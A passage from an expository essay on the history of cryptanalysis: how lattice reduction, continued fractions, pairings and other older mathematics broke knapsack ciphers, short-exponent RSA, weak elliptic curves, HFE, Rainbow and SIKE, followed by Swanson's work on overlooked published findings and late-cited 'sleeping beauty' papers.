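Shamir found an attack in 1982. It recovers a close approximation to the ratio of the secret inverse multiplier to the modulus, which is 18/61 for the small key. When the receiver multiplies a public number a by 18, she gets some multiple of 61 plus a secret number s. For the first public number, 34 × 18 = 10 × 61 + 2. Dividing both sides by 34 × 61 gives

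18/61 = 10/34 + 2/(34 × 61).

The last term is tiny because the secret number 2 is small, so 10/34 is very close to 18/61. The full list is below, where k is the number that multiplies 61 in each case.

| Public number a | Multiple k | Secret number s | k/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 2 | 0.2941 |
| 51 | 15 | 3 | 0.2941 |
| 58 | 17 | 7 | 0.2931 |
| 55 | 16 | 14 | 0.2909 |
| 22 | 6 | 30 | 0.2727 |

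The true ratio is 0.2951, and the fractions for the smallest secret numbers come closest to it. An attacker sees only the first column, but she also knows that the secret list is superincreasing, so its first few numbers must be small compared with the modulus. The corresponding fractions k/a must therefore be nearly equal.

She can turn this into inequalities by cross-multiplying. For the first and third rows, 17 × 34 − 10 × 58 = 578 − 580 = −2. For the first and fourth rows, the difference is −6. With a realistic key of 100 numbers, the products are around 2^400 and the differences only around 2^100. Random whole numbers would almost never give products this close, so usually only the true values of k fit.

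*Integer Programming and Cryptography* (Lenstra, 1984) describes a version with four public numbers. These numbers give three pairs of linear inequalities, with the four values of k as unknowns. Finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities is called integer programming. The receiver has shuffled her list, so the attacker doesn't know which public numbers come from the smallest secret ones. But the attacker can try every choice of four, because the number of choices grows only as the fourth power of the list's length.

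Once the attacker has the values of k, she knows the ratio approximately, which is enough. Any fraction between 5/17 and 13/44 works for the small key, such as 23/78. Multiplying the public numbers by 23 and taking remainders on division by 78 gives 2, 3, 8, 17 and 38. This list is superincreasing and its sum is less than 78, so she can decrypt with it even though it differs from the receiver's. The ciphertext becomes 147 × 23 = 3,381, which leaves the remainder 27. Since 27 = 17 + 8 + 2, she reads 10110, as the receiver does. From then on she can decrypt messages about as fast as the receiver can.

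### Lenstra's algorithm for a fixed number of variables

To claim that the attack was efficient, Shamir needed a fast way to solve the integer program. Integer programming is NP-complete in general, but Hendrik Lenstra had recently found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of variables. *The History of the LLL-algorithm*, which Smeets wrote in collaboration with Lenstra and other participants, describes how Lenstra found it.

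In May 1980 Peter van Emde Boas and Alberto Marchetti-Spaccamela were looking for a fast way to decide whether a triangle contains a point with whole-number coordinates. A large triangle always does, and for a small one you can check the few points nearby. But a triangle can be so thin that it might miss every point, and so long that there are too many nearby points to check. Van Emde Boas asked Lenstra, who replied at once that Gauss's lattice reduction would solve it.

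You stretch the plane until the triangle is equilateral. The square grid of whole-number points becomes a slanted lattice, which you reduce by Gauss's method. The lattice points then lie on evenly spaced parallel lines. If the triangle is large compared with the spacing, it must contain a lattice point. Otherwise, at most three of the lines cross the triangle, and you can check those lines one at a time.

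The two men came back to Lenstra's office that October to discuss the solution. Lenstra wanted to get on with his work and asked them why the triangle was interesting. They told him it was a special case of integer programming. Van Emde Boas left to teach a class, and when he returned 45 minutes later, Lenstra had extended the method to any number of dimensions. The extended method replaces the triangle with the region that the inequalities define, and the lines with slices that have one dimension fewer than the region. Each slice is a smaller integer program, which you solve by the same method. The number of slices depends only on the number of variables, but grows very quickly with it.

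Lenstra circulated a preprint in April 1981. He told Smeets that he would probably not have found the algorithm if nobody had asked him about the triangle. The old mathematics was two-dimensional reduction, which he recognised immediately, but he still had to find a usable reduction method for higher dimensions.

### What Shamir's attack proved

Shamir solved only the special knapsacks that come from multiplying a superincreasing list by a secret number, and only the simplest of the constructions that Merkle and Hellman had proposed. *Scientific American* reported in August 1982 that he had shown how to solve the knapsack problem rapidly, which Lenstra corrected in his article. A general knapsack problem with 100 numbers is an integer program in 100 variables, and Lenstra's algorithm would be slower on it than trying every subset.

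Even for these, the attack doesn't work on every key. Shamir claimed to have proved that it breaks almost all of them if ciphertexts are less than twice as long as messages. Lagarias wrote in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem* that the proof relied on a plausible but unproved assumption that the integer programs from real keys behave like random ones. He removed the assumption and covered every fixed ratio of ciphertext length to message length. For keys of n numbers, he proved that the share that survive is at most a constant divided by n. The attack's running time is polynomial in n but grows at least exponentially with the ratio, because longer ciphertexts require more variables.

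Nobody seems to have used Lenstra's algorithm to break an actual key. In 1984 Lenstra had not heard of anyone implementing it, and Odlyzko later wrote that it was mostly of theoretical interest because its polynomial running time had a high degree. It was used to prove that the attack would stay efficient as keys grew. The working attacks used a different algorithm, which began as an improvement to one step of Lenstra's.

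### How LLL finds short vectors

Lenstra proved that his first method of reducing a lattice runs in polynomial time when the number of dimensions is fixed. He suspected that this was also true when the number varies, and that his analysis was too crude to show it. László Lovász found a better method instead.

Lovász told Smeets that he was writing a book about the ellipsoid method, a technique for linear programming, and wanted to close a small gap in the theory. He hadn't set out to improve Lenstra's algorithm. To close the gap, he had to approximate several real numbers at once by fractions with the same denominator. He experimented with 1, √2 and √3 on a pocket calculator, subtracting whole multiples of the numbers from one another. Most of the rules he tried slowed down, but eventually he found one that kept making progress. He then remembered that Lenstra had talked about short lattice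 vectors in a lecture in Bonn, and generalised his rule to lattices.

The resulting algorithm, LLL, works on an ordered list of basis vectors. It subtracts whole-number multiples of earlier vectors from later ones, as in two dimensions. It then compares the lengths of neighbouring vectors, counting only the part of each that is perpendicular to all the vectors before the pair. If swapping the two would reduce the squared length of this part in the earlier position by more than a quarter, LLL swaps them and continues. It stops when no pair meets this condition.

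This doesn't take too long because the number of swaps is limited. The first vector alone, the first two, the first three, and so on form groups, and each group spans a box. Swapping vectors 4 and 5 changes only the volume of the box that the first four span, because every other group contains either both vectors or neither. The square of that volume falls by more than a quarter. If the vectors have whole-number coordinates, the squared volumes are positive whole numbers, so they can't keep falling indefinitely. Lenstra's original method moved a very short vector from the end of the list straight to the front, which reduced the first volume but could increase all the ones in between.

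Lovász explained the algorithm to Hendrik Lenstra in a letter dated 12 December 1981. Lenstra's younger brother Arjen had been using the original method to factor polynomials, and the new one implied that they could be factored in polynomial time, which specialists had thought impossible. Hendrik spent several days looking for a mistake. The three published the algorithm in *Factoring Polynomials with Rational Coefficients*.

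In *On breaking generalized knapsack public key cryptosystems* (1983), Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, treated Shamir's problem as a search for short lattice vectors and replaced the integer program with LLL. He couldn't prove that his attacks would work, but one of them performed well in tests against a knapsack variant that Ronald Graham and Shamir had designed.

### Finding the message without the key

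Shamir and Adleman attacked the structure hidden in the key. In *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems* (1985), Lagarias and Odlyzko instead looked for the message directly, so their attack didn't depend on how the receiver had constructed her list. They built a lattice in which the message is a short vector.

For the small key and the ciphertext 147, the lattice has six basis vectors. Five of them each contain a single 1 and the negative of one public number: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −34), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −51), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −58), (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −55) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −22). The sixth is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 147). Adding the first, third, fourth and sixth gives

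(1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0).

The last coordinate is zero because 34 + 58 + 55 = 147, and the other five are the message. This vector has length √3, or about 1.73, while the basis vectors have lengths from 22 to 147. Apart from its negative, every other non-zero vector in the lattice is longer. The attacker runs LLL on the six basis vectors and checks whether a vector of this form appears in the output. If it doesn't, she replaces 147 with 73, which is the sum of the whole public list (220) minus 147, and searches for the message with its zeros and ones swapped.

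The margin is narrow in this example. Because 34 + 22 is one more than 55, the lattice also contains (1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1), which has length 2. Such coincidences are common when the public numbers are small and rare when they are large. Lagarias and Odlyzko measured this by the density of a list, n / log₂(max a), where max a is the largest number on the list. The density is roughly the length of the message divided by the length of the ciphertext. The small key has density 5 / log₂ 58, or about 0.85. A Merkle–Hellman key with the usual parameters has a density of about 0.5.

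They proved that for almost all lists with density below 0.645, the message vector is the shortest non-zero vector in the lattice. The bound comes from counting the other vectors that could be as short. If at most half of the message's bits are ones, the message vector has length at most √(n/2), and at most about 2^(1.547n) vectors with whole-number coordinates are that short. If the numbers on the list are random and go up to B, the lattice contains any given one of these other vectors with probability roughly 1/B. When B is larger than 2^(1.547n), the probability that it contains at least one of them shrinks to zero as n grows. The density is then below 1/1.547, or about 0.646. The small key's density is above this limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though its message vector happens to be the shortest.

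The theorem also doesn't guarantee that LLL will find the shortest vector. Lagarias and Odlyzko could prove only that LLL succeeds for densities below about 4.8/n, which for 100 numbers is less than 0.05. It did much better when they tested it on random lists with a Cray-1 supercomputer, trying up to five orderings of the basis for each list. With 20 numbers and a density of 0.67, they found the message in all 50 tests. With 40 numbers and the same density, they found it in six out of nine. With 50 numbers and a density of 0.5, they found it in two out of three, and each run of the reduction took around 14 minutes.

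Two groups later raised the bound from 0.645 to about 0.9408. One of the researchers, posting to the Cypherpunks mailing list as bal (1993), recalled that the two groups had reached essentially the same result at about the same time. The improvement comes from subtracting ½ from every bit of the message. Each coordinate is then ½ or −½, so the vector has length √n/2 for every n-bit message. For a message with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the earlier vector was about 1.4 times as long. Fewer other lattice vectors are as short as the new one, so the method works at higher densities. The bound cannot rise much further, because at densities greater than 1 two different messages can produce the same ciphertext.

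These results reduce most low-density knapsack problems to finding the shortest vector in a lattice, which is itself hard in high dimensions, so they don't make the general knapsack problem easy. But Nguyen and Stern report that reduction algorithms solved such cases with up to 100 or 200 numbers, which was enough to make the ciphers impractical. Designers couldn't avoid this attack by using several hundred numbers, because the size of a public key grows at least as the square of how many numbers it contains.

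### The iterated cipher

Merkle and Hellman had also proposed disguising the secret list several times, each time with a new modulus and multiplier. When Shamir's attack became public, Hellman recommended this version to anyone using the basic one. With the small key, the receiver would multiply 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22 by a second secret number, take the remainders modulo a number greater than 220, and publish the result.

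Repeating the multiplication hides the list better, but not completely. Lagarias, in *Knapsack Public Key Cryptosystems and Diophantine Approximation*, showed that ratios between the public numbers still have unusually good approximations by fractions with a common denominator. After one multiplication, the error is smaller than expected by chance by a factor of about 2^n. After two, the factor is about 2^(n/2), which for 100 numbers is still 2^50. Lagarias could find these approximations by looking for short lattice vectors. Using them to recover the key was harder, because each multiplication adds another unknown ratio and the equations are no longer linear. He had a trick that seemed to work for two multiplications, but no general method.

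Adleman proposed an attack on the iterated cipher too, but it relied on an assumption that failed in numerical examples. Lagarias and Odlyzko read messages encrypted with three small double-round keys without undoing either round. Ernest Brickell then broke the cipher for any number of rounds in 1984. Nguyen and Stern describe the Merkle–Hellman scheme as insecure for all realistic parameters after his attack.

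### Whether the necessary mathematics was old

The dates of the lattice algorithms are more informative than the age of lattice theory about how long the mathematics needed to break the knapsack ciphers went unused. Much of the theory concerns which short vectors exist, whereas an attacker has to find one. A theorem of Minkowski, for example, guarantees that every lattice contains a nonzero vector below a certain length, but it doesn't give a fast way to compute one. Gauss's method does compute short vectors, but only in two dimensions.

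| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1978 | Merkle and Hellman publish their cipher |
| April 1981 | Lenstra circulates his integer programming algorithm |
| 12 December 1981 | Lovász describes his reduction algorithm in a letter |
| March 1982 | The University of Amsterdam issues the LLL paper as a report |
| 20 April 1982 | Shamir finds his attack |
| 2 July 1982 | Lenstra submits the LLL paper to a journal |
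| April 1983 | Adleman presents his attacks with LLL |
| 1983 | Lagarias and Odlyzko present their direct attack |
| 1984 | Brickell breaks the iterated cipher |

The date of Shamir's attack comes from Gina Kolata's article in *Science* of 28 May 1982, which dhp (1982) copied to Usenet under the title *Knapsack Code Broken*. Lagarias gave the year as 1981 in one paper, but he gave 1982 in the other, and Kolata spoke to Shamir within weeks of the discovery. If Lenstra's algorithm was the last piece Shamir needed, the waiting time was about one year, compared with 11 years for SIKE. Adleman's use of LLL came just over a year after the Amsterdam report.

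However, Shamir might not have needed Lenstra's algorithm. As soon as Odlyzko heard about the attack, he suggested using continued fractions, a classical method for finding the best simple fractions to approximate a number. Shamir told Kolata he had known that Lenstra's algorithm might be unnecessary, and had included it to show that the attack would remain efficient against variants. Odlyzko later confirmed that continued fractions break the basic cipher with its usual parameters, and that they are simpler and more effective. By this account, all the mathematics for this attack was available in 1978, and the waiting time was nearly four years.

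Even so, an attacker who knew continued fractions would first have had to realise that the public key contained a ratio to approximate, and nobody could have looked that up in 1979. Hellman told Kolata that his group had tried similar approaches and failed to make them work. Odlyzko credits several other researchers with many of the crucial observations before Shamir, but the work he cites is from conferences in the spring and summer of 1982. A good number theorist might have found the attack in 1979 if someone had told her that continued fractions were relevant. Odlyzko's quick response doesn't settle this, because he had already heard about Shamir's analysis.

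Continued fractions would not have taken her much further either. They fail even against the basic cipher if the secret numbers range from about 2^200 to 2^300 instead of from 2^100 to 2^200. The direct attack on messages required finding short vectors in a lattice with one more dimension than the key has numbers. The closest thing to a latent result for that attack is Ulrich Dieter's 1975 method of calculating shortest vectors. Lagarias and Odlyzko mention it among several alternatives to LLL that "might perform well in practice", but report no tests of it. They chose LLL because it was the only algorithm proven to run in polynomial time and find reasonably short vectors.

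Wide reading in 1979 would not have been enough to break the knapsack ciphers as a family, unless Dieter's method could have handled dozens of dimensions. Cryptographers needed an efficient algorithm, and they began using one against ciphers almost as soon as it existed.

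## How much older mathematics other breaks used

Nobody used Kani's theorem against SIKE for 11 years, but cryptographers used new lattice algorithms against the knapsack ciphers within about a year. Seven more breaks, from the 1980s to 2022, give a better idea of which delay is more typical.

### RSA with a short private exponent

An RSA public key consists of a number N, which is the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. The sender encrypts a message by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder on division by N. The receiver decrypts the result the same way, using a secret exponent d. Decryption time is roughly proportional to the length of d, which normally has about as many bits as N. A shorter d is useful when the receiver is a smart card that exchanges messages with a much faster computer. But Wiener (1989), in *Cryptanalysis of Short RSA Secret Exponents*,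 showed that anyone can work out d from the public key if d has up to about a quarter as many bits as N.

Decryption undoes encryption only if d × e is one more than a common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. In Wiener's own small example, N is 8,927 and e is 2,621. The secret values are p = 113, q = 79 and d = 5. The least common multiple of 112 and 78 is 4,368, and 5 × 2,621 = 3 × 4,368 + 1. Since 4,368 is half of 112 × 78 = 8,736, doubling both sides gives

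10 × 2,621 = 3 × 8,736 + 2.

The fraction 2,621/8,736 is therefore almost exactly 3/10. An attacker doesn't know 8,736, but she knows N, which is only 191 larger. When she divides 2,621 by 8,927, she gets 0.2936, slightly less than 3/10. She then needs to find a simple fraction just above that number, and continued fractions do this quickly.

She starts by dividing 8,927 by 2,621, which goes 3 times and leaves 1,064. Then 1,064 goes into 2,621 twice and leaves 493, so 2,621/8,927 = 1/(3 + 1/(2 + …)). She cuts this expression off at successive points, rounding the last whole number up where necessary to stay above 0.2936. Her first three guesses are 1, 1/3 and 1/(3 + 1/3), which is 3/10.

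To test 3/10, she divides 10 × 2,621 by 3 and gets 8,736, with a remainder of 2. If 8,736 is (p − 1)(q − 1), then p + q is 8,927 − 8,736 + 1 = 192, so the midpoint of the two primes is 96. Since 96² − 8,927 = 289 = 17², the primes are 96 + 17 = 113 and 96 − 17 = 79. Because the remainder is 2, the denominator 10 is 2d, so d is 5. The guesses 1 and 1/3 fail the same test because they give midpoints of 3,153.5 and 532.5, and the midpoint must be a whole number. The number of guesses grows at most in proportion to the number of digits in N, and for a 1,024-bit N the attack finds values of d up to about 2^255.

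Wiener's attack on RSA with short private exponents used only old mathematics. He took continued fractions from a 1969 textbook by Donald Knuth. Dujella, a number theorist, traces the result to a classical theorem of Legendre, which says that any fraction a/b within 1/(2b²) of a number must appear in that number's continued fraction expansion. RSA's inventors published the system in February 1978 and Wiener's paper is dated 3 August 1989, so the attack took at most 11½ years to find. The wait was shorter if nobody considered short private exponents until later, but people already wanted faster decryption by 1982, when Quisquater and Couvreur published another way to achieve it.

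Cryptographers also knew about continued fractions, which Odlyzko had suggested using against the knapsack ciphers in 1982. They had not yet connected them to RSA with a small private exponent d, but a specialist who heard of the connection could probably have written out the attack in a day.

### The Weil pairing

In 1985 Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed using elliptic curves for key exchange. The main attraction was that index calculus, the best method for ordinary discrete logarithms, didn't seem to work on them. Maurice Kraitchik had developed index calculus in the 1920s. To find discrete logarithms modulo a prime, you raise the base to random powers and keep the remainders that are products of small primes. Each one gives a linear equation in the logarithms of those primes. After solving the equations, you multiply the target number by random powers of the base until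 the result is also a product of small primes, then calculate the target's logarithm from theirs. Points on an elliptic curve have no obvious counterpart to the small primes this method needs.

The Weil pairing, named after the mathematician André Weil, offers a way around this. It takes two n-torsion points P and Q and produces a number w(P, Q) in a finite number system, or field. It also turns addition of points into multiplication of numbers:

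w(P + R, Q) = w(P, Q) × w(R, Q).

If R is the sum of a copies of P, then w(R, Q) is w(P, Q) raised to the power a. To find a, an attacker can compute both numbers and then use index calculus to solve an ordinary discrete logarithm problem instead of the one on the curve.

The difficulty is the size of the field. For a curve over the numbers modulo p, the field has p^k elements, where k is the smallest positive whole number for which n divides p^k − 1. Miller (2006) points out in *The Weil Pairing and its Efficient Calculation* that k is almost always about as large as p. With a 256-bit p, w(P, Q) would then be too long to write down.

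Supersingular curves are an exception. The curve y² = x³ − x is supersingular if p leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4, and it then has p + 1 points. When p is 43 it has 44 points, and 11 of them form a group that could serve for a toy key exchange. The number 11 does not divide 43 − 1 but does divide 43² − 1, which is 42 × 44, so k is 2 and the field has only 43² = 1,849 elements. Likewise, a supersingular curve over a 256-bit prime leads to a field of 512 bits, far short of the 3,072 bits that ordinary discrete logarithms need for comparable security.

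Menezes, Vanstone and Okamoto presented this attack at a conference in May 1991, in *Reducing Elliptic Curve Logarithms to Logarithms in a Finite Field*. It embarrassed several people who had written about elliptic curves. Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes (2008) recall in *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* that early authors often used supersingular curves as examples because their points were easy to count, and later regretted it.

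Miller had come very close to the attack six years earlier. Miller (2007), *Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, describes a talk he gave at IBM in December 1984, where the computer scientist Manuel Blum challenged him to show that elliptic-curve logarithms are at least as hard as ordinary ones. Miller realised that the Weil pairing related the two problems, but in the wrong direction for Blum's purpose. He still found a fast way to compute the pairing and wrote up the method in late 1985. The best earlier method took exponential time, according to the abstract reproduced in *Miller's Weil Pairing Algorithm*. He also saw that the ordinary logarithms would almost always be in a field too large for an attack. Supersingular curves were an exception, which he calls "a case I missed".

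Miller's algorithm was the last piece of the attack to become available, so the waiting time was about five and a half years. This treats the manuscript as public from late 1985 because it circulated widely, although no journal published a version until 2004. Someone who had the manuscript and knew to try the algorithm on a supersingular curve needed only to work out k. Here too, only the connection was missing, and one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography had nearly made it before the first papers appeared.

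### Curves with p points and curves of high genus

After 1991, designers looked for curves that were safe as well as convenient. At a 1992 conference, Atsuko Miyaji proposed curves over the numbers modulo p that have exactly p points, called anomalous curves. They seemed like a good choice because the standard attacks take about √p steps on them. *The Discrete Logarithm Problem on Elliptic Curves of Trace One* (Smart, 1999) showed that an attacker can find discrete logarithms on these curves about as fast as an honest user can multiply a point by p.

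If a map turned points into ordinary numbers and addition of points into addition of numbers, finding how many copies of P add up to Q would take a single division. Nobody knows how to define such a map directly on a curve modulo p. But number theorists had long known one for some of the points on curves over the p-adic numbers, which extend arithmetic modulo p to arithmetic modulo p², p³ and so on.

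Smart's attack needs only arithmetic modulo p². The attacker extends P and Q to points modulo p² by adding a digit to each coordinate, then multiplies both points by p. Since the original curve has p points, p copies of any point add up to zero modulo p. Modulo p² they leave a small discrepancy, and the p-adic map converts the discrepancy into a number between 0 and p − 1. If Q is m copies of P, then Q's discrepancy is m times P's, modulo p. In Smart's example p is 43 and the discrepancies are 19 for P and 3 for Q. Since 16 × 19 = 304, which is 3 more than a multiple of 43, m is 16. On a curve with a different number of points, the attacker would have to multiply by that number instead, and her arbitrary choice of digits would change the discrepancies, so their ratio would no longer give m.

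Smart took the properties of the map from Joseph Silverman's 1986 textbook. After he announced the attack on the internet, he learned that Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki had found roughly the same method, as had Igor Semaev. Semaev (1998), *Evaluation of discrete logarithms in a group of p-torsion points*, had reached its journal on 30 August 1995. The wait was therefore about three years from Miyaji's proposal, or nine years from the textbook, since people could have chosen an anomalous curve as soon as elliptic-curve cryptography existed. A specialist with the textbook would still have had to think of multiplying by p to remove the arbitrary digits, but this adaptation was short, and Smart's whole paper is four pages long.

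In 1989 Koblitz proposed a more elaborate system based on the Jacobians of curves of high genus, in which users add pairs of polynomials. He expected discrete logarithms to be at least as hard to find there as on elliptic curves, because the objects are more complicated. Koblitz and colleagues later called this a "rookie mistake". In 1994 Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang showed that index calculus works on these Jacobians, with polynomials of low degree in place of small primes. In 2008 an elliptic curve over a field of 2^163 elements was still adequate, but a genus-163 curve over the two-element field was not, even though its group is about the same size.

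This break came five years after Koblitz's proposal, and the attackers had to adapt index calculus to Jacobians. At least two of them had been interested in both subjects before the proposal. Adleman had published an index calculus algorithm in 1978, and Miller recalls that Adleman and Huang asked him in 1986 for an introduction to abelian varieties, which include Jacobians.

### Breaks that needed a new algorithm or idea

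Other breaks also used old mathematics, but it was not enough by itself. In the early 1980s a Federal Reserve bank in California wanted to protect transactions with discrete logarithms in the field of 2^127 elements, and Hewlett-Packard was starting to make chips for this. In 1983 Ryoh Fuji-Hara gave a talk at IBM called "How to rob a bank", about a faster version of index calculus for such fields. Don Coppersmith, who worked at IBM, then devised a much faster one. Miller recalls that it found logarithms in this field in seconds. Index calculus was 60 years old, but Coppersmith had to invent a new algorithm to make the attack that fast.

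The public key of Jacques Patarin's 1996 encryption scheme HFE (Hidden Field Equations) is a system of quadratic equations in many unknowns. Anyone who can solve the equations can read the message. Bruno Buchberger had published a general algorithm for solving polynomial equations in the 1960s. It converts a system of equations into an equivalent one, called a Gröbner basis, from which the solutions are easy to extract, much as you solve linear equations by eliminating unknowns one at a time.

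A method for solving equations was clearly relevant to a cipher made of equations, but the existing algorithms were too slow. According to *Algebraic cryptanalysis of HFE using Gröbner bases*, the systems were far too large for any implementation of Buchberger's algorithm. In 2003 Faugère and Joux, in *Algebraic cryptanalysis of hidden field equation (HFE) cryptosystems using Gröbner bases*, reported using a new algorithm, F5, to solve Patarin's first challenge, with 80 unknown bits, in two days of processor time. Seven years had passed before the theory was used to break HFE, but the attack came almost immediately after F5.

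Rainbow, a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, is harder to classify. In 2022, when it was a finalist in NIST's competition, Beullens recovered a key in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The version he broke has a public key of 64 quadratic functions in 96 variables, over a field of 16 elements. The private key includes a 32-dimensional space of inputs for which every function is zero. An attacker who finds one non-zero input in this space can recover the rest of the key with older attacks.

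Beullens picks an input x at random and considers P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y), where P is the whole list of functions. Because P is quadratic, this expression is linear in y. With a probability of about 1 in 15, it is zero for some non-zero y in the secret space. Such a y satisfies 64 linear equations as well as the quadratic ones. The linear equations reduce the unknowns from 96 to 32, few enough for existing software to solve the system. Each guess at x took 3 hours and 32 minutes to check, so the attack needed 53 hours on average. Beullens estimated that it takes 2^61 elementary operations, compared with 2^123 for the best earlier attack.

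He called this a "simple observation", and any specialist could have checked it in 2005, but no one had published it. The idea that broke Rainbow was new, though short and elementary. It built on his earlier paper, Beullens (2020), *Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow*, which redescribed the scheme in terms of these secret spaces.

The breaks of the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 are even further from the SIKE pattern. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint, which people sign instead of the file, so two files with the same fingerprint share a signature. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced such pairs for MD5 in 2004 and an attack on SHA-1 in 2005. Since about 1990, cryptanalysts had been tracing how small differences between inputs spread through a cipher. Wang's group had to work out, step by step, which differences would cancel out inside each function, and they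 could not have taken these from an older theorem.

### Schemes that survived

Some old schemes have survived decades of attacks. Robert McEliece's encryption scheme of 1978 hides a message by adding errors that only the owner of a secret error-correcting code can remove. Better decoding methods have forced its users to choose larger keys, but it was still unbroken in July 2022, when NIST advanced a version of it to another round alongside SIKE. Beullens wrote that year that Oil and Vinegar, the signature scheme on which Rainbow is based, had withstood all attacks since 1999 when used with suitable parameters.

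Survival of this kind shows that a large body of relevant mathematics can be available for decades without producing a break. It doesn't rule out a latent result, since SIKE would have been on a list of survivors in June 2022, and Rainbow a year earlier.

One failed attempt to use old mathematics did leave a detailed record. In September 1998 Silverman, whose textbook Smart had used, circulated a plan to attack elliptic curves in general. He called it xedni calculus because it reverses the steps of index calculus. It extended points modulo p to points with ordinary rational coordinates, then used a formula of Jean-François Mestre and ideas from the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture to make useful relations among them more likely. According to Koblitz and colleagues, the companies promoting elliptic curves feared that their competitors at RSA would declare the system broken.

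Mathematicians analysed the plan and found that it would take longer than exponential time. There are too few rational points with small coordinates, the same reason Miller gave in 1985 for thinking index calculus would not work on elliptic curves. By 2007 Silverman had examined four such plans, and all of them failed. Yet Smart's attack also extends points modulo p to a larger number system, and it works perfectly on the curves it applies to. Someone who knew only that both methods existed would have had little reason to prefer Smart's.

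### How often only the connection was missing

The table puts these seven breaks beside SIKE and the knapsack ciphers. It leaves out the hash functions, which have no keys to recover.

| Break | Older mathematics | Missing step | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack ciphers, 1982–84 | Continued fractions; lattice reduction in two dimensions | New algorithm for most of the family | About 1 year; nearly 4 for the basic cipher if continued fractions were enough |
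| Discrete logarithms in the field of 2^127 elements, 1980s | Index calculus, 1920s | New algorithm | None |
| RSA with a short private exponent, 1989 | Continued fractions | Connection | At most 11½ years |
| Supersingular elliptic curves, 1991 | Weil pairing, with Miller's algorithm of 1985 | Connection | 5½ years |
| High-genus curves, 1994 | Index calculus, 1920s | Adaptation | 5 years |
| Anomalous elliptic curves, 1995 | p-adic logarithm, in a textbook by 1986 | Short adaptation | 3 years, or 9 from the textbook |
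| HFE, 2003 | Gröbner bases, 1960s | New algorithm | Almost none |
| Rainbow, 2022 | Standard algebra | New idea | None |
| SIKE, 2022 | Kani's theorem, 1997; gluing formulas, 2000 | Short adaptation | 11 years |

In two of the nine cases, only the connection was missing. Three more needed an adaptation that people with the right training could make fairly quickly. The waiting times for these five cases range from about three years to at most 11½ years. The other four needed a new algorithm or idea. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, if you count multiplying by p as obvious, the anomalous curves become a third case where only the connection was missing. But it would still be hard to argue that connections alone explain most of the breaks.

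The breaks that needed the least work also did limited damage. Wiener's attack doesn't affect RSA with a private exponent of normal length. The chance that a random curve over a 256-bit prime is supersingular is only around 1 in 2^128, and designers can easily check for both supersingular and anomalous curves. In all three cases, the old mathematics applied to a special choice of key or curve, which users could avoid. SIKE is the only case in the table where a short adaptation of published mathematics destroyed a leading candidate for a standard.

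These nine cases are not a random sample, because cryptographers remember breaks that make good stories. A surprising old theorem makes a better story than a faster equation solver, so the table may exaggerate how often old mathematics was decisive. The table also can't show how often a search through old mathematics succeeds, because most people who try a theorem against a cipher and get nowhere don't publish. Xedni calculus is a rare exception.

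## Why a published result can go unused for years

People outside cryptography also overlook useful published results. The most closely studied examples come from medicine, where Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, began looking for them in the 1980s.

### Two literatures with no shared readers

Swanson coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published facts but that nobody has drawn. In the simplest pattern, some papers show that A affects B and others show that B affects C. If nobody reads both sets of papers, nobody asks whether A affects C. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) were especially interested in pairs of literatures that don't cite each other and that no other paper cites together.

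Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, he found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for papers on these blood properties that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. His argument joined 25 articles about fish oil to 34 about the blood changes that might help patients. In 1986, he became the first to publish the conclusion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

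In April 1988 researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 Raynaud's patients. Swanson quoted their conclusion that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". A trial this small is better evidence that Swanson had found a hypothesis worth testing than that fish oil is a good treatment. Applying a theorem to a cipher requires no trial, because the theorem's conclusion holds if the cipher meets its conditions.

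In 1988 Swanson also published eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency. This time a few doctors had already made the direct connection. In 1973 H. Vosgerau had reported that magnesium injections quickly and consistently ended migraine attacks in ten patients. According to Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, other authors cited this report only twice in the next 15 years. In the decade after that, they cited it 14 times and two other neglected papers on the subject 43 times. All but two of these 57 citing papers also cited Swanson's article, so his article probably revived the earlier work. Vosgerau's title had stated the connection plainly, but Swanson guessed that doctors ignored the paper because too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could affect migraine.

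### Papers that wake up late

Information scientists use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that attracts little attention for years and then a burst of citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22 million from all the natural and social sciences, going back to 1900.

"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" gave each paper it studied a "beauty coefficient". To calculate it, you plot the paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year in between, you subtract the actual number of citations from the line's value and divide the result by the actual number, or by 1 if there were no citations. Then you add up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and then ten in a single year scores 45.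 If it had gained one more citation each year until it reached ten, it would score zero. The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions, which chemists and others began citing heavily around 2002.

Ke and colleagues found no gap in the scores separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree. Mathematics was among the fields that produced the most extreme cases. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields.

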